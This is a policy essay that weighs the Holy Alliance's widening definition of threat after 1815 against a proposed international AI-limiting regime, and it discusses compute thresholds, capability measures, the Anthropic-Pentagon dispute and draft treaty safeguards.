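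At the same time, the government formally cancelled most of a January 2025 rule that would have created a worldwide licensing system and controlled the weights of some AI models. It had stopped enforcing the rule in May 2025, after protests from industry and allies. Morrison Foerster finds that the controls have expanded over the long run, though unevenly.

### The dispute over Anthropic

The American government's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk is harder to classify. Governments usually use supply-chain rules to stop hostile powers from sabotaging the equipment they buy or spying through it. Anthropic is an American company, and the Pentagon was its customer. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the dispute began when the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons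 or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions.

The government argues that Anthropic's ability to influence how its models behave is itself a security risk. An army that relies on software has reason to worry if the supplier objects to some of its missions and can change the software. On this view, the government was still guarding against suppliers who interfere with military equipment, and had only recognised that a friendly country's company could do so too.

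The other view is that the government used a security power to punish a company for the terms it wanted. That would widen the power's purpose, because disagreement with a customer is not sabotage. The courts have not settled the question. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that in August a federal court in California found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one and accepted the government's argument about risk. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

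### Measuring ability instead of compute

A limit on what models can do would not have to fall every time training became cheaper. Finke suggests that such a limit, for example on AI that can copy itself or carry out serious cyberattacks without help, might not need conditions for relaxing it, because it would address the danger directly. But nobody has yet written a definition of these abilities that developers could not get around.

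In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that might help define the threat. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of training. Lower perplexity means better prediction. Pachocki hoped the measure could "inform shared safety standards" (thezvi, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Eight days later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

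Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomes the idea of shared measures but objects that perplexity does not capture reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a pretraining loss (another way of expressing perplexity) of about 0.876 and scores 137 on an index of general ability. OpenAI's o3 has a worse loss, about 0.902, but scores 149. A rule that banned models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3.

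Kaplan also argues that the measure is easy to game. According to oaoage, developers could change their number by reorganising training or reformatting the test. A limit might also push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Kaplan works for a competitor of OpenAI, but the same problem appears in Anthropic's own models. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss and scored 130, 133 and 140.

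A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied open-weight models, which anyone can download, and found that ability rose about half as fast among those with the same perplexity as it did among the best ones overall. If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the rate of progress. Developers would probably also put more effort into whatever the cap did not cover.

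Kaplan would rather combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, and harder to game all at once. But somebody has to choose the measures, and an AI regime that started with these three could later add political persuasion or the ability to replace workers. Each addition might look like a technical improvement to the test. A compute limit is cruder, but changing the number can't extend it to a new kind of danger.

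OpenAI's proposal would not create such a regime. As Kaplan describes it, each company would adopt the limits for itself and promise not to cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. This leaves open who would decide whether a company had reached that point.

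## Does the precedent carry over to an AI regime?

People who want the great powers to cooperate today often cite the Concert of Europe as a model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Concert of Powers for a Global Era* calls a new concert the best and most realistic way to advance world order. In a paper for RAND, Lascurettes notes that Franklin Roosevelt used the Concert as a guide in planning the United Nations, while Woodrow Wilson had meant the League of Nations to be its opposite. The Holy Alliance gets less attention, though Engelsberg Ideas' *Alternative international orders* uses it to consider how today's autocracies might support one another. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the Holy Alliance with a regime for limiting AI, so the argument that such a regime would repeat the allies' history is a reconstruction.

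### The argument in four steps

1. After 1815 the allies' definition of threat widened from France to revolution anywhere in Europe.
2. Five features of the alliance caused this. Its purpose was open-ended, its members judged cases in which they had a stake, they acted on dangers that lay in the future, no outside body could overrule them, and the rulers who defined the danger feared for their own thrones.
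3. An AI regime would have the same five features.
4. So an AI regime's definition of threat would tend to widen too.

The conclusion is only interesting if "widen" refers to the regime's purpose. A regime that limits training compute has to extend its reach as methods improve, which is clear without the precedent. The precedent would add a reason to expect members to use the regime against things other than the catastrophe it was set up to prevent, such as political dissent or a foreign competitor.

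The argument above relies heavily on one precedent. Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and concluded that a comparison can be useful even when the two cases differ greatly, for instance as a warning about policies that failed. That is a fair reason to use a precedent as a warning, but here it is used to make a prediction. The prediction will hold only if the features that caused the widening in the 1820s are also present in an AI regime.

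### Whether the alliance widened its definition

Only three of the five powers adopted the Troppau doctrine. Britain rejected it. France attended Troppau only as an observer and later invaded Spain largely for its own reasons. The allies' formal definition of a threat hardly changed, since the treaty of 1815 still named only France.

That did little to help the Neapolitans, because Austria had its own definition and an army on the Po, and no other power was going to stop it. The same could happen under an AI regime. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China must both accept any lasting change to a compute limit, but either may use force on its own if it finds the evidence credible. One member could therefore act on a wider definition while the official one stayed fixed for years.

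The eastern powers changed their view of Spain's new constitution. In a note read at Troppau in December 1820, which the Austrian Academy of Sciences has published, Britain pointed out that the allied sovereigns had formally acknowledged the constitution at the Spanish king's request and had kept their envoys in Madrid. Two years later they decided to recall those envoys. They were partly responding to the radicals who had taken power in Madrid in the meantime, but they were also rejecting a constitution they had acknowledged.

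The three powers' definition of a threat later narrowed again. In 1830 they accepted a revolution in France, the one country their treaties named. Three members of the Concert acted on a wider definition for a while, in places they could reach and where nobody would fight them. That is enough to worry a small country outside an AI treaty, but it does not show that a definition of threat keeps growing once it has been widened.

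### Interest and wording

The argument is weakest in claiming that the alliance's design caused the widening. The alliance had all five features in both 1820 and 1830, yet the eastern powers intervened against the revolution in Naples and not against the one in Paris. The features therefore cannot explain the difference, and what each power stood to gain or lose explains it much better.

*The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey of research, describes several theories of how power shapes international institutions. In the starkest, international bodies merely reflect the power of their members. In others, strong states design rules to favour the outcomes they want, or use informal influence to bend rules they did not design. If these theories are right, the wording of an AI treaty would matter less than which governments were strong enough to exploit it.

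National interest explains only part of what happened in 1820. Austria sent an army to Naples because it wanted to keep its hold on Italy. But the general rule in the Troppau Protocol came from Russia, which had almost nothing at stake in Naples but believed that revolution was a single European danger. Russia could put that belief on the agenda because the allies had agreed in 1815 to meet about anything that affected Europe's "repose".

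If the allies had agreed to discuss only France, Metternich would probably still have sent his army, but it would have looked more like Austria's private war. The alliance's open-ended purpose made it easier for Austria to present its own concerns as shared by all the allies. It also gave governments a general principle they could use again after the revolution in Naples was over.

The rulers' fear for their thrones was an interest, so the argument already includes part of the objection to it. Whether an AI regime would widen its purpose depends a good deal on whether its strongest members had a similar fear.

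### How AI development differs from revolution

An accusation that a government is hiding AI chips would be much easier to check than Metternich's theory that a committee in Paris was directing Europe's revolutions. If one government accuses another of hiding 10,000 chips in a warehouse, inspectors can go there and count them. Chip production is also concentrated in a few companies. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and only ASML makes the lithography machines that production depends on.

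Ideas are harder for an AI regime to track than chips, because so many people can hold them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, that the top AI conferences draw about 70,000 people, and that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge. Governments could probably keep track of the 5,000, but tracking the millions would require more surveillance than the Carlsbad Decrees imposed.

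Hatz cites critics of the nuclear comparison who object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect, is largely in private hands and poses risks that experts dispute. These are good objections, but they make AI more like the revolutions that the Concert's powers intervened against.

Some proposals for AI governance also have open-ended purposes. A Lawfare article criticizes a United Nations report for listing dozens of "amorphous" risks. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) covers risks from malicious use to threats to international peace and human survival. It also warns that a regulatory gap in any one country could grow into a global risk. It calls this the "barrel effect", presumably after the saying that a barrel holds only as much water as its shortest stave allows.

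The Russian government had similarly argued that a breach of the 1815 settlement anywhere weakened every state. The argument is stronger for software, because a model released in one country works just as well in another, whereas the Spanish constitution could have no effect in Naples until Neapolitans wanted it.

Another difference is that the eastern monarchs were judging a danger to their own position. Training a large model does not depose anyone, so an official who checks a data centre in another country has much less at stake.

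That holds only while governments see AI as an ordinary industry. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warn that advances in AI could upset the balance of power between states, and describe a form of deterrence in which rivals respond to any state's bid for dominance with preventive sabotage. Scher and colleagues think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with one to ten people. A government that believes this has good reason to see a foreign laboratory as a threat to its survival. It might judge the evidence as Metternich judged the evidence from Naples, though its fear would be better founded than his because the laboratories certainly exist.

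The scale of the possible harm is the best reason to treat AI differently. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of researchers from the top AI conferences, in which 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people. Europe was able to recover from Napoleon, but extinction would be permanent, so a government facing that risk can reasonably act on weaker evidence than Castlereagh demanded.

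Taken far enough, however, this reasoning removes every limit on intervention, because the worse the catastrophe, the smaller the risk that seems to justify intervening. Nobody can tell a risk of one in a million from one in a billion, so any activity that someone could connect with extinction would be grounds for intervention. Alexander reasoned in a similar way when he blamed American independence for the French Revolution. A government also has to consider the chance that an attack on a data centre starts a war between nuclear powers.

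The possibility of extinction justifies giving an AI regime a wide reach, because members would need to block every serious route to extinction. That is not a reason to also use the regime to prevent job losses or a rival's commercial success, since people can recover from losing their jobs and a government can survive a rival doing well.

Distance and expense protected many revolutions in the 1820s, because invasions cost a great deal and the eastern powers could not get an army across the Atlantic. AI could make enforcement much cheaper. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes surveillance systems that gather data on people automatically and help governments act against opponents in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that a regime could save a copy of a perfectly loyal AI model and keep replacing its AI workforce with fresh copies. Such a regime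 could avoid the problem Alexander faced when he could not rely on his own guards.

Cheap enforcement would also reach across borders. The draft by Scher and colleagues includes an option to fit chips with a mechanism that lets the treaty's Executive Council disable them remotely if inspectors cannot verify how their owners use them. This is far gentler than a six-year occupation, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that better surveillance could also stop bioterrorists or people plotting a coup. But expense would no longer deter members of an AI regime from intervening, so they would need rules to protect weak countries as the ocean protected Buenos Aires.

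The comparison with the 1820s is therefore weakest for a regime that covers only large clusters of chips. It becomes more worrying as the regime extends to research and as its leading members come to believe that their own power depends on the outcome.

### A training method published outside the treaty

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and makes governments register any cluster of more than 16 advanced chips. A university in a country that never joined then publishes a method that cuts the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2. A jump this big has happened before, since Scher and colleagues cite the same figure for the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

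A model that used to take 10²⁴ operations to train would now take about 1.4 × 10²³, so sixteen chips could train it in a little over three months instead of two years. The country has no large data centre and has not threatened anyone.

The Troppau rule applied to changes that the allies considered illegal and that endangered other states. Publishing the paper would break the members' research rules, which the country never accepted, and would weaken the compute limit everywhere. The members would try persuasion first, but could use force if the government refused to suppress the paper and stop the research.

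Force would not contain the method, because people all over the world would already have copied it. It could only frighten other researchers, much as Kapodistrias had hoped to discourage rebels in other countries.

Castlereagh would have asked what evident practical danger the country posed, and to whom. In his dispatch of December 1820, published by the Austrian Academy of Sciences, he calls interference an extreme right that must be "limited by the necessity of the especial Case". By that test, publishing a paper would not justify an attack. But if the country's government then secretly began training a potentially dangerous model, a state in danger could act after explaining itself to its allies.

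Sixteen chips fit in one rack, and the run might finish before anyone noticed it. Castlereagh could wait because armies moved slowly and he knew roughly how strong they were. His looser wording of January 1821 would allow intervention too soon, because a government could call its lead in AI an "essential interest" and attack the university at once.

Under a fixed technical list, the treaty gives nobody a right to act against the university, because publishing a paper is not a training run above 10²⁴ operations. It also gives nobody a right to act against someone who uses the university's method to train the kind of model the treaty was supposed to prevent, because that training takes only 1.4 × 10²³ operations. To restore the original protection, the members would have to reduce the compute limit to that figure and register every cluster of more than two chips, but neither change would bind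 the country where the method came from.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues falls between Troppau and Castlereagh. Members may use force over restricted research, even in a country outside the treaty, but they may presume that someone is aiming at superintelligence only if the training limits are broken. If someone publishes a method, members would need credible evidence of that aim. Such evidence might not be hard to find, since many AI companies openly say they want to build systems better than people at every mental task.

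Castlereagh's answer seems right for the paper itself, because bombing a university would not undo the publication. But it would be safe only if the members could tighten their own limits within days and detect small clusters abroad, and they may never be able to detect clusters of two or three chips.

### Would any limit have stopped the armies?

There are at least five ways to keep a regime to its purpose. A useful test of each is whether it would have kept Austria out of Naples in 1821 or France out of Spain in 1823.

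| Limit | Naples, 1821 | Spain, 1823 | Cost if the AI danger is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closed list of threats | Only if it banned action on anything else and somebody enforced the ban | The same | Members cannot respond to a new route to the danger |
| Changes only by consent | No | No | The least worried member sets the pace |
| The same rules for the strongest members | Probably not | No | Strong members may leave |
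| An expiry date | No | No | Protection may lapse while the danger remains |
| An independent finding of fact | Possibly | Probably not | Delay |

The lists that the allies drew up in 1815 and at Verona required them to act in certain cases but left them free to act in others. If the lists had banned all other interventions, Austria and France would have breached them, but Britain was not prepared to fight either country over it. A plain breach might still have lost Austria the support of Alexander, who liked to think that he kept to the treaties.

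Aarne and Petrie describe a stricter version, which they call a ratchet, in which rules built into AI chips could only become more permissive. After a serious incident, for example, governments might ban almost all large computations on new chips and then add exceptions as they learned what was safe. Nobody could later use such a system to widen the definition of threat. But the members would have to ban a great deal at the start, and they couldn't extend the ban if better methods made smaller computations dangerous. If the AI danger is real, a list that members can never extend is probably the riskiest of the five limits.

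In 1820 the eastern powers could not make the Troppau doctrine a rule for all five powers, because changes required consent and Britain refused. The march on Naples went ahead anyway. Requiring Naples's consent would not have helped, because the allies recognised only its king, and he had agreed to the intervention. In *Results of the Congress at Laybach*, a letter of 1821, Metternich praised Alexander for supporting it. France did not need to change any rule to intervene in Spain, because no rule prohibited it.

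In an AI regime, a requirement for unanimous consent could block a necessary restriction. Members could let a large majority decide instead, but Aarne and Petrie point out that the majority might then target one state, for instance by slowing down a type of chip used mainly by that state. The majority would be using a safety system to settle a political or commercial quarrel, the kind of widening the limit was supposed to prevent.

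Castlereagh's demand that the great powers apply the Troppau doctrine to themselves might well have ended it, because Alexander would probably not have let a foreign army decide whether he governed Poland properly. Austria, however, could still have relied on its treaty with Ferdinand to justify intervening in Naples.

France is an odder case, because it was the only great power already subject to a rule of this kind. The treaty of 1815 allowed the allies to agree on measures against a revolution in Paris. This did not deter Louis XVIII from attacking a revolution in Madrid, because he did not intend to start one in France, and a rule that applies equally to all members restrains only those who might want to do what it forbids.

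This makes equal rules more promising for AI, because the United States and China lead its development and a compute limit would affect them first. The draft by Scher and colleagues already allows some inequality, since inspections of military and intelligence data centres might be less intrusive. They concede that other countries might find this unfair, which could weaken the agreement.

Equal rules may lead powerful members to decide they would do better without the agreement. Aarne and Petrie show when this happens in a simple model of two rivals. Each values mutual restraint at 1 and winning an AI race at *W*. A race has a probability *p* of ending in catastrophe. If it does not, the side that cheated first wins with probability *q*. Losing and catastrophe are both worth 0. The expected value of cheating is therefore *W* × (1 − *p*) × *q*, and the agreement is stable if this is less than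 1. If *W* is 1.5 and *p* is 0.1, neither side gains by cheating unless *q* is above about 0.74.

Suppose the members add restrictions unrelated to catastrophe, and these reduce the value of restraint by a tenth, to 0.9. A member then gains by cheating if *q* is above about 0.67, so the agreement is more fragile. Restrictions that fall only on outsiders don't change the threshold. In this model, powerful members have a good reason not to widen the definition in ways that restrict them, but no such reason to spare anyone else.

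Expiry dates would have been a poor remedy in 1820 because the timing would have been terrible. If the allies had made the Quadruple Alliance for five years instead of twenty, it would have run out on 20 November 1820, the day after the eastern powers signed the Troppau Protocol. Those powers would have been renegotiating the alliance at the height of their alarm, with a much broader text already on the table. Britain might have left, but that would not have kept Austria out of Naples, and a new five-year alliance of the remaining powers would still have been in force when France invaded Spain.

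The American Defense Production Act is a modern example. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, to let the government direct industry towards military needs. Congress has since renewed it many times for fixed terms. Each renewal was a chance to narrow the act, but Congress often added to it instead, and has extended its definition of "national defense" to cover energy, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* lists the act among the most promising existing powers for overseeing advanced AI.

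An expiry date could also end an AI agreement just because its members had quarrelled. But leaving the date out does not guarantee that the agreement will last. Finke explains that international law allows a state, under strict conditions, to leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances. Finke thinks a likely example would be a country outside the agreement gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members had.

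An independent finding of fact might have helped Naples the most. If the allies had promised not to act until a neutral commission reported, the commission would have found a real secret society and a mutinous army, but no plan to attack anyone. Metternich would probably have wanted to march anyway. But Russia's ministers had doubts about relying on force, and the report would have given them a better argument for mediation. Without Russian support, Austria might have hesitated, though it had threatened to act alone.

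Much would have depended on who appointed the commission. The German governments' investigators at Mainz started work after the ministers at Carlsbad had announced that plots existed.

A commission would have been less useful in Spain, where the facts were hardly in dispute. France complained that events in Spain disturbed French tranquillity, and no commission could have disproved that.

Chips are well suited to this kind of check. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a member must open a suspected site within 24 hours once the Executive Council calls for an inspection. The suspected country and the country that requested the inspection must both approve the inspectors, and no country has to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year. But the council acts only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites.

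The danger of AI is harder to establish than the number of chips a country has. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the chance of human extinction over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the agreement. Governments might reject the estimate, or accept it and still disagree about how much risk the benefits of AI are worth. Finke's alternative is to ask the experts narrower questions, such as whether researchers have solved a list of safety problems agreed in advance. Experts could answer these with more authority, but members might discover too late that they had left a problem off the list.

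Any independent finding also takes time. Members who believe that a training run could kill everyone will want permission to act before the finding is made in an emergency, and they may be right to want it. Metternich would have asked for the same permission in the autumn of 1820, when he was threatening to march on Naples without waiting for Alexander.
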